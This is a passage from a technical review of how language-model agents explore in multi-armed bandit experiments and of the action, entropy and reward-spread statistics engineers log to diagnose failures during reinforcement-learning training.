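- K·MinFrac(t) starts from the share of the first t rounds that went to the least-used arm. They average this share over runs and multiply it by the number of arms, K, so that perfectly even use scores 1. If the value stays high as the run goes on, the agent is not narrowing its choices down, which they call a *uniform-like failure*.
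- GreedyFrac is the share of rounds in which the agent pulls an arm with the highest average reward so far.

Suppose there are three arms, C is the best, and an agent plays two runs of ten rounds. Each cell gives the arm chosen and its reward.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | A 1 | B 0 | C 0 | A 1 | A 0 | A 1 | B 0 | A 1 | A 1 | A 1 |
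| Run 2 | A 0 | B 1 | C 1 | C 1 | B 0 | C 1 | C 0 | C 1 | A 0 | C 1 |

From round 5 onward, the agent never pulls C in run 1 but pulls it four times in run 2, so SuffFailFreq(5) is 0.5. The least-used arm gets 10% of the pulls in run 1 and 20% in run 2, an average of 0.15, so K·MinFrac(10) is 3 × 0.15 = 0.45. Computing GreedyFrac requires an average reward for every arm, so the count starts in round 4. In each run, six of the remaining seven pulls go to an arm with the highest average reward so far, so GreedyFrac is 6/7, or about 0.86.

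Both runs also earn a total reward of 6. An analyst who looked only at reward and GreedyFrac would find no difference between them, although the agent settled on the wrong arm in run 1.

### GPT-4 on a five-armed bandit

In their main test, Krishnamurthy and colleagues used five arms and 100 rounds. The best arm had an average reward of 0.6, and the others 0.4. They tested the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 along with Llama 2, so the results are dated, but later studies reused the set-up and the statistics. The basic prompt described the arms as buttons, listed every past pull and asked only for the next choice. Other prompts added a hint to explore, replaced the list with each arm's number of pulls and average reward, asked for written reasoning, or asked for a probability distribution over the arms instead of a single arm.

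The table gives some of the results for GPT-4, which did better than the other two models. Reward is the median over runs, scaled so that the expected reward is 1 for always pulling the best arm and 0 for never pulling it. Each GPT-4 row summarises 10 runs, and each algorithm's row summarises 1,000.

| Agent | Median reward | SuffFailFreq(50) | K·MinFrac(100) | GreedyFrac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
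| UCB | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, asked for a distribution | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and reinforced reasoning | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB (0.63 vs. 0.55), but in 5 of its 10 runs it never pulled the best arm during the second half. UCB failed this way in 2% of runs. If GPT-4's true failure rate had also been 2%, the chance of five or more failures in ten runs would have been below one in a million. The difference in reward could easily be noise. Random payouts alone give the mean reward of ten such runs a standard error of about 0.08 on this scale, and a median is noisier than a mean.

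GPT-4's runs also fell into two groups, those in which it settled on the best arm almost at once and those in which it rarely chose that arm. The runs that settled on it early kept the typical reward high over 100 rounds. In longer runs, UCB keeps improving (its median rose to 0.70 at 200 rounds), whereas an agent that has abandoned the best arm cannot learn that the arm was best. Krishnamurthy and colleagues checked this with 20 runs of 500 rounds. More than 60% were suffix failures, and GPT-4's reward fell well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

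With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had about the same suffix-failure rate as the greedy algorithm, but it pulled the best-looking arm in only 52% of rounds, so pure greed does not explain its failures. When GPT-4 had to return a distribution, uniform-like failures replaced the suffix failures. In a 200-round follow-up, K·MinFrac fell over time for the algorithms but not for GPT-4, which also earned clearly less reward.

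Only one combination of model and prompt avoided both failures: GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summarised history and written reasoning, with a reminder to reason at the end of the prompt. Over 40 runs of 200 rounds, it had suffix failures in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when it received the raw history instead. The difference is about one run versus five, so the benefit of the summary is less certain than the failure of the basic prompt. Ranking by median reward would again have favoured the wrong prompt, since the median was 0.54 with the summary and 0.65 without it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that another group later got good results from GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the same five-armed task by reweighting the rewards in the history, which also suggests that the form of the history matters.

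Most of this would not have shown up in an easier bandit. With four arms and a gap of 0.5, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures under most prompts, even though it chose greedily nearly all the time. When the best arm gives a reward far more often than the others, a few pulls are usually enough to find it.

### Why single decisions were hard to judge

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran a test that required much less computation. They generated 30-round histories, showed each one to an agent, and asked only for the next pull. They then counted how often the agent chose the arm with the highest average reward so far and how often it chose the least-tried arm.

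The results depended heavily on which algorithm had generated the histories. UCB chose the least-tried arm 46% of the time after random histories but only 9% of the time after its own, because its own pulls had already evened out the uncertainty between arms. One GPT-3.5 prompt that failed in full runs scored between UCB and Thompson sampling on both measures.

A bandit has only one state, but for an agent that learns from its history, the history acts as the state, so the agent's action frequencies depend on which histories it encounters. Comparing two agents on the same set of histories leaves out the histories each agent would have produced itself, and suffix failures develop through those histories. For example, an agent that drops an arm slightly too quickly gets no further evidence about that arm, so it has no opportunity to correct itself.

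### Action coverage in Gemma 2

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looks for the causes of such failures in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Its experiments used buttons with normally distributed rewards, and each run lasted 50 rounds.

The first measure was *action coverage*, the share of arms that the agent has pulled at least once. Across 64 ten-armed bandits, the smallest model covered an average of 40% of the arms and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three covered only about 25%. UCB starts by trying every arm, so it covers all ten in ten rounds. The models' coverage hardly rose after round 10 because they had already settled on the best arm they had tried. Settling on an action before the evidence supports it is called *premature commitment*.

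An analyst can compute coverage without knowing which arm is best, so the measure is easy to apply outside bandits. It is also easier for an agent to do well on coverage than on SuffFailFreq. In run 1 of the made-up trace, the agent had covered every arm by round 3 and still abandoned the best one.

Low coverage isn't always a mistake. With 20 arms, the larger models covered at most 45% of them, yet the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models finished with less regret than UCB, which spends 20 of its 50 rounds trying each arm once. Schmied and colleagues regard this result as an artefact of the short runs. Coverage also depended on the labels. With ten arms labelled by number instead of colour, the largest model covered almost 90% of them.

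### Frequency bias

An agent may pull an arm repeatedly because the arm has given high rewards, or merely because the arm already accounts for most of its past pulls. These explanations are hard to distinguish in an ordinary log, since an arm that gave high rewards early on is usually also the one pulled most often.

Schmied and colleagues constructed the histories themselves to separate frequency-driven choices from reward-driven ones. They started with a few random pulls, repeated the last one up to 100 times, and then recorded the model's probability for each of the ten arms. They counted a choice as frequency-driven only if the model picked the most frequently pulled arm when another arm had given better rewards.

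The smallest model picked the frequent arm 96% of the time, and its policy entropy fell as the repetitions increased. The largest picked it 14% of the time and tended to choose the arm with the highest reward instead. Both models can repeat an action many times in a row, but for different reasons, and only the constructed histories show the difference. Schmied and colleagues call the smallest model's tendency *frequency bias* and suspect that it comes from pretraining on text, since agents trained by imitation also tend to copy their own earlier actions.

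### The knowing-doing gap

In another test, Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute the score of every button and act on the scores. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button the model scored highest also had the highest true UCB score. By that standard, 87% of the calculations were correct.

Even so, the model usually did not press that button. After reasoning correctly, it chose the greedy action 64% of the time according to the paper's introduction, and 58% according to its results section. The results section also reports that it chose the action UCB would have taken only 21% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this mismatch between reasoning and action the *knowing-doing gap*.

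The paper's definitions narrow down what the gap consists of. A greedy action presses the highest-scoring button among those the model has already tried. Once the model has tried every button, the greedy choice is also UCB's choice, so it counts as correct. Every action categorized as greedy is therefore one where the model passed over a button it had never pressed.

In the paper's example response, the model gives the untried buttons an infinite score and says it will explore them later. It then states that green has the highest score and presses green. At least in this example, the model drew the wrong conclusion from its own scores and then acted on that conclusion, so an analyst who checked only the calculations would miss the error.

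### What fine-tuning changes

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on bandit rewards to fine-tune the two smaller models on their own written reasoning. Regret fell for both. The smallest model's coverage of ten arms rose by 12% after an initial dip. With ten or fewer repetitions in the history, its share of frequency-driven choices fell from 70% to 35%, but the bias remained strong after many repetitions.

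Two further experiments support Schmied and colleagues' diagnosis that the models explore too little. Forcing the models to try every arm once at the start reduced regret more than any other remedy tested, and brought the largest model close to UCB even without fine-tuning. The models could choose reasonably well once they had information about every arm, but did not collect it on their own. Adding a reward of 1 for trying each new arm during fine-tuning raised coverage from 50% to 70%.

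Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, got a less favourable result with Qwen 2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models either on worked examples of UCB or by reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward, one of which was 1 whenever the model's choice matched UCB's. The trained models had average regret comparable to that of UCB and Thompson sampling, including on runs six times as long as those in training. But they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best arm early. Some of the models trained to match UCB outperformed it on average by giving up on an arm after a few low rewards.

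These findings are compatible because coverage records the first pull of each arm, while a suffix failure depends on later pulls. Training can lead an agent to try more arms but drop the best one sooner. An engineer who monitored only average regret would conclude that Chen and colleagues' training had fixed the exploration problem, even though some runs had become worse.

### Premature commitment in GPT-5

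In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) framed an ordinary two-armed bandit as a delegation task. In each round, a language model handed an arithmetic question to one of two peers, which answered correctly with fixed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Choi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 in 30 runs of 50 rounds each.

A histogram for each agent showed how often it chose the better peer. UCB's histogram had a single peak towards the high end. Each language model's histogram had two peaks, one near 50 choices and the other near 0, because the model settled on one peer within the first few rounds and seldom switched. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two language models in several settings, but it still often settled on one peer after very little testing. The prompt already contained a summary of each peer's record, an instruction to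 reason carefully and a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. These resemble the features that helped GPT-4 in 2024.

The peers were hard to tell apart. Even if an observer gave each peer 25 questions, the worse one would score higher in about one run in five. Some runs should therefore end on the wrong peer under any method, and a run that spends 50 rounds with the worse peer would lose only five correct answers on average. The models differed from UCB in how early they stopped testing. Choi and colleagues also varied the better peer's success rate from 0.1 to 0.9, and the two-peaked pattern persisted. Qwen made a much less excusable error in some of these runs, sending nearly every question to a peer with a success rate of 0.1 when the other's was 0.5.

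They used Qwen to test what kind of help would fix the problem, this time with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. They measured the share of runs in which the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Help given to Qwen | Runs ending on the worse peer |
|---|---|
| None beyond the usual prompt | 50.0% |
| The UCB formula in the prompt | 23.3% |
| UCB scores from an external calculator | 0.0% |

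The 50% in the first row is the expected result for a selector that commits to a peer at random. Giving Qwen the formula helped, but it chose as well as UCB only when given the finished scores. Gemma often calculated the scores correctly but didn't act on them. The models and prompts differ, though, and Gemma's lapses all involved untried arms, and a two-armed bandit has very few of those. The two results therefore don't show whether models in general act on correct scores.

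### Fitting a learning model to the choices

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran 200 simulations of 100 rounds for each condition with DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models chose between two planets, X and Y, and could answer with only one token, so they could not reason in writing.

In one condition both planets gave a reward with probability 0.25, so neither was a better choice and total reward was uninformative. At the most deterministic settings, between 90% and 97% of runs had at least 80% of their choices on one planet. This pattern was not visible in averages across runs. In one setting, DeepSeek chose each planet 50% of the time overall, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. Human players in an earlier study had nearly the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.18.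 The models almost always started with planet X and often stayed there because of an early win.

When X gave a reward with probability 0.75 and Y with probability 0.25, the same rigidity could be mistaken for skill. At the most deterministic settings, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds. The best total was 74.2 rewards, compared with an expected 75 for always choosing X. As with the easier bandit that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, the gap of 0.5 between the reward probabilities meant that committing early carried little risk.

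To summarise each agent's behaviour in two numbers, Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted a standard model from psychology. After a reward r, the agent updates its value for the chosen planet by a fraction A of the surprise, and it then chooses according to the difference in values:

V ← V + A(r − V)

P(Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ[V(Y) − V(X)]))

A is the *learning rate*. A low value means each new reward changes the agent's estimate only slightly. The *inverse temperature* τ measures how consistently the agent picks the planet it values more. The agent chooses at random when τ is zero and always picks the planet it values more when τ is very high. With equal planets, the average estimated learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22. Almost all estimates of τ were 5, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed.

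Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. The cap on τ makes these numbers hard to interpret. Suppose an agent has settled on X, values it at its true average of 0.25 and values Y at 0. With τ at its cap of 5, the formula gives X a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.25)) ≈ 0.78, so the agent would switch in about 22% of rounds. At the most deterministic settings, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after about 3% of losses and hardly ever after wins. Matching 3% would require a τ of about 14. The fitted model therefore understates how rigid the choices were, and the learning rates may be distorted to compensate. The model also has no term for repeating the last action, so it cannot separate frequency bias from confidence in a value. Wang, Ward and Zhang propose adding one.

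Raising the sampling temperature did not produce useful exploration. At the highest setting, Gemini switched planets after 51% of losses and 32% of wins in the unequal condition, and its total fell from 74 to 50 rewards. UCB also tries inferior arms, but it favours those with the most uncertain value estimates and explores less as evidence accumulates.

### Newer models and tasks with prior knowledge

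Options in real tasks usually have meaningful names, and a model may rely on these names instead of testing the options. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) compares helpful names with misleading ones. With three arms and helpful names, Qwen3-32B had tried only one arm by turn 9 and had no regret. With misleading names, it tried 1.7 arms on average, and its normalised regret rose to 0.79. An evaluation that used only helpful names would have given it a perfect score without testing whether it could explore. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all three arms in both cases, and its regret rose only from 0.13 to 0.27. Newer models therefore differ considerably in how much they explore.

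In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, on a task closer to practical use. The models chose batches of experiments from seven datasets in chemistry, biology and materials science. The datasets already contained the results, so the researchers could score every choice, as in a bandit. Coverage of individual actions means little with so many candidates, so they measured how far each proposed experiment was from those already in the prompt.

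The reasoning models stayed closer to past experiments than every statistical method in the comparison except one, which changes one feature of the best candidate at a time. Yet the models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. Akke and colleagues argue that the models sincerely try to explore but cannot identify which experiments would be informative. They call this a competence gap rather than a gap between intention and action.

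How strongly a trace expressed an intention to explore had zero correlation with how novel the chosen experiments were, which is consistent with the stated intention having no effect on the choice. A model's statement that it is exploring therefore can't replace measuring where its choices fall. Akke and colleagues found clearer evidence about the cause of the clustering when they removed the history of past experiments from the prompt and the models explored again.

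### From bandits to tasks with changing states

Krishnamurthy and colleagues expect models that fail at bandits to fail at harder tasks too. Success at bandits is weaker evidence of how a model will do on those tasks. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which reuses the suffix-failure statistic, describes the bandit as a minimal "unit test" for exploration, and a program can pass a unit test and still fail as a whole. The remedy that worked for GPT-4, a summary of each arm's average reward, is useful when the agent has pulled every arm many times. If the best choice depends on the user or the situation, the agent may have only one or two results for each combination, and the averages summarise very little.

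The statistics also need changes. For the warehouse robot, lifting is the best action beneath an ordered shelf and a mistake elsewhere. To look for suffix failures, an analyst would have to count the best action separately in each kind of state, and the robot may visit some states too rarely for a reliable count. K·MinFrac no longer indicates a fault, because a competent robot may use its actions evenly if different states require different actions. GreedyFrac would require estimates of long-term value instead of average immediate rewards. Action coverage is still easy to calculate, but state coverage would be more informative, because a robot can use all six actions within a minute and never enter the east aisle.

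Mistakes also have different consequences in a bandit. After a bad pull, every arm is still available with the same reward distribution, so the analyst can add up the losses pull by pull. How much the warehouse robot lost by turning into the west aisle depended on what happened next.

Some direct evidence shows that results from simple bandits do not always transfer. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that in a two-armed bandit, thinking before answering made o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash behave more like people. With four arms whose payouts changed over time, the models deliberately sought out uncertain options much less than people did, even with larger thinking budgets.

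Schmied and colleagues also applied their fine-tuning to tic-tac-toe, where each move changes the board. Against an opponent that moved at random, the smallest Gemma model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. The fine-tuning therefore helped outside bandits too, but the improvement does not establish that greediness or frequency bias had caused the poor play. When the prompt did not list the legal moves, the fine-tuned model reached only 0.45, which suggests that it had trouble working out which moves were legal. This problem could not have appeared in a bandit experiment, because every arm is legal in every round.

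## Action records kept during training

Training an agent can take days, and a run that goes wrong early wastes the rest of that time. Engineers therefore log statistics about the agent's actions as well as its reward during training. They hope to catch a failure before the reward falls and to learn what caused it. When Chen and colleagues trained bandit models, average regret improved while some runs became more likely to abandon the best arm, which shows why reward alone is a poor monitor.

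### What the logs contain and how engineers read them

Three records of an agent's actions are common: policy entropy averaged over the states the agent visits, the KL divergence between the policy before and after an update, and action counts from evaluation runs, in which the agent stops learning and exploring. Action counts from training runs can mislead because many agents explore by taking random actions. If an agent does so in 90% of its steps, its training counts look nearly uniform whatever it has learned.

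*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) turns the usual interpretations of such records into automatic checks. The program, RLExplorer, monitors a training run and warns the engineer when a record looks abnormal. Most of the interpretations in the table come from this paper. The last column adds another possible cause of the same pattern.

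| Record | Pattern | Usual reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Falls gradually to a low level | The agent is learning | It is settling on a bad action |
| Entropy | Drops sharply | The agent has stopped exploring | The task is easy |
| Entropy | Stays flat for a long time | A bug in the learning targets or gradients | Several actions are equally good |
| Entropy | Fluctuates severely | The learning rate is too high | The agent keeps reaching different states |
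| KL divergence | High between successive updates | New experience differs from the old | The agent has found a better strategy |
| KL divergence | Low for a long time | The policy has converged | The policy is stuck |
| Action counts | One action dominates | The agent is stuck in a local optimum | The task calls for that action |

A *local optimum* is a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would do better.

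RLExplorer calculates the KL divergence on a fixed batch of states and warns if it exceeds 0.1. Because the states stay the same, a high value must come from a change in the policy. Average entropy can also change because the agent visits different states. If the agent reaches a new part of its environment, where it is still uncertain which action to take, average entropy rises even though the agent has not become less certain in any state.

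### An automatic check for repeated actions

RLExplorer also checks for *action stagnation*. It warns if an agent repeats an action more than 10 times in one episode (a single run of the task), or if two successive episodes have more than 10 identical actions. Engineers can change the threshold, and many would have to, because a competent warehouse robot driving down a 15-cell aisle would trigger the default warning.

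To measure RLExplorer's accuracy, Bouchoucha and colleagues collected 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The programs contained 12 known faults, such as missing exploration or a network updated too rarely. RLExplorer found 10 of them, or 83%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%. The 83% is for the whole tool, which checks rewards, states and network weights as well as actions. The paper gives no separate results for each check, so the accuracy of the stagnation warning is unknown.

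RLExplorer's rate of false alarms is also unknown. The tool raised extra warnings on some of the faulty programs, and Bouchoucha and colleagues judged by hand that these warnings were generally related to the main fault. Measuring the rate properly would require running the tool on programs known to have no faults.

Bouchoucha and colleagues also asked 15 developers to find five planted faults. The developers found an average of 0.87 faults in 15 minutes without the tool, and a further 3.13 in 10 minutes with it. Everyone used the tool second, so familiarity with the program may explain part of the gain. Bouchoucha and colleagues acknowledge that one symptom can have several causes.

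### One dominant action, two diagnoses

In 2023, Khlifi and colleagues made an early attempt to explain a failure using these records. They trained five algorithms on seven foraging tasks and three warehouse tasks, using ten random seeds. In the foraging tasks, agents of different levels move around a grid and must combine their levels to collect some of the food. IQL, VDN and QMIX belong to the Q-learning family, while MAA2C and MAPPO adjust action probabilities directly. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of *PPO* (proximal policy optimisation), which clips each update to limit how much it can change an action's probability.

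MAA2C clearly outperformed MAPPO on the foraging tasks over ten seeds. To explain the difference, Khlifi and colleagues plotted the agents' entropy, update divergence and action use on one foraging task, with a single seed. MAPPO relied heavily on one movement action, while MAA2C used a broader range. MAPPO's policy also appeared to be stuck for more than a million steps.

They suggest that clipping caused MAPPO to settle too early on a poor policy. But they also say that tight clipping slows learning and loose clipping makes it unstable, so clipping could explain almost any poor result. Training MAPPO with several clipping limits would have tested their explanation.

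The warehouse diagnosis was that the Q-learners' stored experience contained too few examples of "no operation", an action that the successful algorithms, MAPPO and MAA2C, used heavily. But the difference in use could also be a result of success, because robots that carry shelves past each other may have more reason to wait than robots that never deliver anything. Adding examples of waiting to the stored experience would help to separate these explanations. Khlifi and colleagues did not test this diagnosis or the foraging one by intervention.

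MAPPO therefore had a dominant action in both environments. Khlifi and colleagues interpreted this based on its returns, treating it as a weakness in foraging, where MAPPO did worse, and as a strength in the warehouse, where it did well.

The Task Switching measure is the softmax of raw action counts, so it exaggerates a small preference more as the evaluation gets longer. Counts of 13 and 12 become 0.73 and 0.27, while counts of 52 and 48 become 0.98 and 0.02. Plain frequencies are safer because they give 0.52 and 0.48 in both cases.

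### A simulated attacker that settled on one action

In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) tracked a PPO agent through 50 training episodes in a simulated network of up to 500 computers. The agent earned rewards for taking control of the computers. For each episode, the researchers recorded the policy's entropy and its dominant action, the one with the highest average probability.

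| Episodes | Entropy | Dominant action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | High | Changes frequently |
| 18 to 27 | Falls to near zero between episodes 19 and 25 | Action 6 |
| 28 to 50 | Near zero | Action 11 |

They conclude that the policy failed internally while its reward was still improving, and that behavioural lock-in and a lasting fall in reward followed. A loss of policy entropy that ends exploration is often called *entropy collapse*.

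The agent fixed on action 6 at about episode 18, before switching to action 11 at episode 28. Its action record therefore showed a warning sign at least as early as the entropy, which also fell before the switch. Goel and colleagues calculated both records from the same action probabilities, so the two are not independent evidence.

The agent's ten episodes with action 6 also looked like lock-in, but it then switched to another action despite having almost no entropy. It had kept action 11 for 23 episodes when training ended, so the record is too short to show whether that choice was permanent.

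Goel and colleagues do not say how many runs these plots represent, and their episode-by-episode account describes a single sequence of events. A single run cannot show that entropy usually falls before reward. Bouchoucha and colleagues warn that most reinforcement-learning experiments need several seeds to support conclusions. Goel and colleagues nevertheless describe the order of events as causal. They could have tested this by training matched agents with a stronger reward for keeping entropy high and checking whether performance still collapsed.

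The paper also gives conflicting interpretations of action 11, connecting to a Git service. The introduction describes it as a low-value action that can inflate reward without advancing the attack. A later comparison calls it a critical action that successful agents come to favour, and the 50-episode analysis treats it as the endpoint of a failure. As with MAPPO's most frequent action, frequency alone cannot show whether action 11 is good or bad.

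Another experiment in the paper provides better evidence about lock-in. Goel and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent in a network of 12 computers and twice disabled the action it relied on most. Its reward dipped briefly each time, then recovered as the agent switched to alternatives. The errors in its value predictions rose about sevenfold at the first intervention, though the reward curve barely showed the disruption. The experiment shows that an agent with a dominant action can still have others to fall back on, but it does not settle what the PPO agent could have done, because the algorithm and the network were different.

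### Early warning from the spread of rewards

Language-model agents often learn by *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no information about which actions to prefer. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) In a group of 16 attempts where a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5 with 8 successes, 0.24 with 15, and 0 with 16 or none.

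*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that a near-zero loss does not mean the model has converged. It recommends monitoring the standard deviation of rewards and the share of groups in which all rewards are equal.

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such records give an early warning. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a bandit task, Sokoban box-pushing puzzles, and Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice. In the bandit task, the model's reasoning was varied at first but became repetitive and deterministic, a failure they call an *Echo Trap*. The table shows when the warning signs appeared in the PPO runs.

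| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Spike in gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Reaches its lowest point around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

In Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards fell 50 steps before performance collapsed, but in Sokoban it gave no early warning. In the bandit, an engineer who stopped the run at step 70 would have lost 50 steps of improvement. A low spread can come from consistent success or consistent failure, and in Frozen Lake it fell while performance was near its best. Gradient spikes were less useful as a warning because the spike in Frozen Lake came at the same time as the collapse.

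Wang and colleagues also tested the suspected cause by training, at each step, only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. Keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed the collapse in Frozen Lake from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it during the experiment. This supports the idea that uninformative groups contribute to the collapse, but it doesn't show that the spread of rewards is a reliable warning sign.

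The 2025 experiments suggested that a steady decline in entropy was healthy and that sudden rises or erratic changes often accompanied a collapse. In the template collapse that Wang and colleagues described in the follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, entropy stayed high, but mutual information fell well before task success did.

Their explanation again involves the spread of rewards. Training usually includes a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference policy, and sometimes a bonus for high entropy. Both apply regardless of the input. When the rewards in a group barely differ, the task contributes less to the update, and these other terms dominate. The model can then keep its reasoning varied without making it depend on the task.

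To test this, they sorted the tasks into four groups by the spread of their rewards and trained a separate model on each. Success and mutual information both fell steadily from the most varied group to the least. Filtering out tasks with little variation in reward also raised a 3-billion-parameter model's peak success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. Filtering did not help everywhere, and on Frozen Lake with GRPO, for example, success fell from 70.9% to 67.9%. When they made most or all of the movements in Frozen Lake random, the advantage of filtering largely disappeared, because differences in reward then reflected luck more than the quality of the actions.

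### Collapse in tool-use training

A tool-using model can fail in a more visible way, by losing the ability to produce a valid tool call. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, observed this while training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on tasks that required several tool calls. Its reward dropped abruptly and its KL divergence from the reference policy spiked and stayed high. They sorted the model's outputs into four categories:

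- A healthy tool call follows the required format.
- A healthy response is ordinary text without any fragments of a tool call.
- A polluted output contains incomplete tool tags or misplaced control markers.
- A collapsed output has almost no content, typically just the marker that opens a tool call followed by the one that ends the turn.

Polluted outputs became more common before collapsed ones became dominant, so counting them gives early warning of collapse. An engineer can count them from the text alone, but only by treating malformed outputs as a separate action. Otherwise, a program that counts every opening marker as a tool call would report heavy tool use just as the model stopped using tools.

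Hao and colleagues argue that the model does not lose its underlying ability. As evidence, they report that models trained only by reinforcement learning remained relatively stable when tested with different tool-call formats. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on worked examples before reinforcement learning prevented its collapse. It also helped the newer Qwen3-1.7B perform better, but that model still collapsed occasionally.

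*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a collapse in a larger coding agent, built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Over 29 logged steps, its training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 and its reward on separate validation tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014. In a typical late run, the agent took one turn and called no tools. It wrote its commands as code blocks in its reply, so they never ran.

The paper suggests monitoring such runs for three signs. The first is a mean turn count close to one, which indicates a terminal failure. The second is a batch with no partially solved groups, meaning that the agent solves each task either on every attempt or on none. The third is agreement below 0.95 between the software that generates the runs and the software that trains on them. In this case, agreement fell below 0.95 at step 21, four steps after learning had stopped and eight steps before the engineers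 ended the run. Monitoring agreement would therefore have saved computing time but would not have warned of the failure in advance.

Tool use can also get worse while its frequency stays the same. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports a Qwen2.5-3B model whose accuracy on mathematics problems first rose during training, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The share of problems on which it used a tool stayed roughly the same, but a growing fraction of its calls failed to execute. An engineer therefore has to count successful and failed calls separately.

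The paper traces the decline to how training assigns credit. The final answer determines the advantage of every token in an attempt, so a successful tool call gets a negative advantage if the answer is wrong. The combined advantage of all the tool-call tokens in a group is

C = (Mσ/N) × (m₊ − m₋)

where M is the number of turns, N is the number of tokens that the model generated, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, counted once per turn. The average number of tool-call tokens per turn is m₊ in correct attempts and m₋ in incorrect ones. If incorrect attempts contain more of these tokens per turn, C is negative, even when most attempts are correct.

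For example, suppose three correct attempts have two turns each and 20 tool-call tokens per turn, while one incorrect attempt has four turns and 40 tool-call tokens per turn. Six of the ten turns belong to correct attempts, so the mean reward per turn is 0.6. Before division by σ, each token in a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.4 and each token in the incorrect one has −0.6. The 120 tool-call tokens in the correct attempts contribute 48 and the 160 in the incorrect one contribute −96. The total is −48, so the update on balance discourages the sampled tool calls even though three of the four attempts succeeded.

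Retries make the problem worse. The model tends to retry after a failed call, which lengthens the attempt and adds tool-call tokens. Retries are more common in incorrect attempts, and the training method gives longer attempts more weight. In 73.6% of the batches, this weighting turned a positive total into a negative one.

The paper tested a remedy that keeps the average advantage of a group's tool-call tokens from being negative. The training also directly compared attempts with and without tools, and repeatedly used calls from earlier correct attempts. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 3.61 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model, and tool execution became more reliable. This supports the diagnosis, although the total gain comes from all three changes.

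### Trouble hidden in averages

Averages over all contexts can hide a problem even when the categories are right. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (January 2026) describes tool-using models whose average entropy, reward and KL divergence remained stable while a growing minority of tokens had extreme probability ratios. A token's ratio is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Extreme ratios appeared mainly after tool calls, when the context included material the model had not written and the reference policy often assigned the model's next tokens a low probability.

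An average can miss rare tokens whose probabilities differ greatly between two policies. Suppose one token in 10,000 has a probability of 0.05 under the current policy and 0.001 under the reference, a ratio of 50, and the policies agree on every other token. This token adds only (ln 50)/10,000 ≈ 0.0004 to the average log-ratio, a common estimate of the KL divergence. But it adds 50²/10,000 = 0.25 to the average squared ratio, which would otherwise be 1. Microsoft's account relates the noise in the training updates to this squared ratio, so a few such tokens can make training unstable while the KL divergence barely changes.

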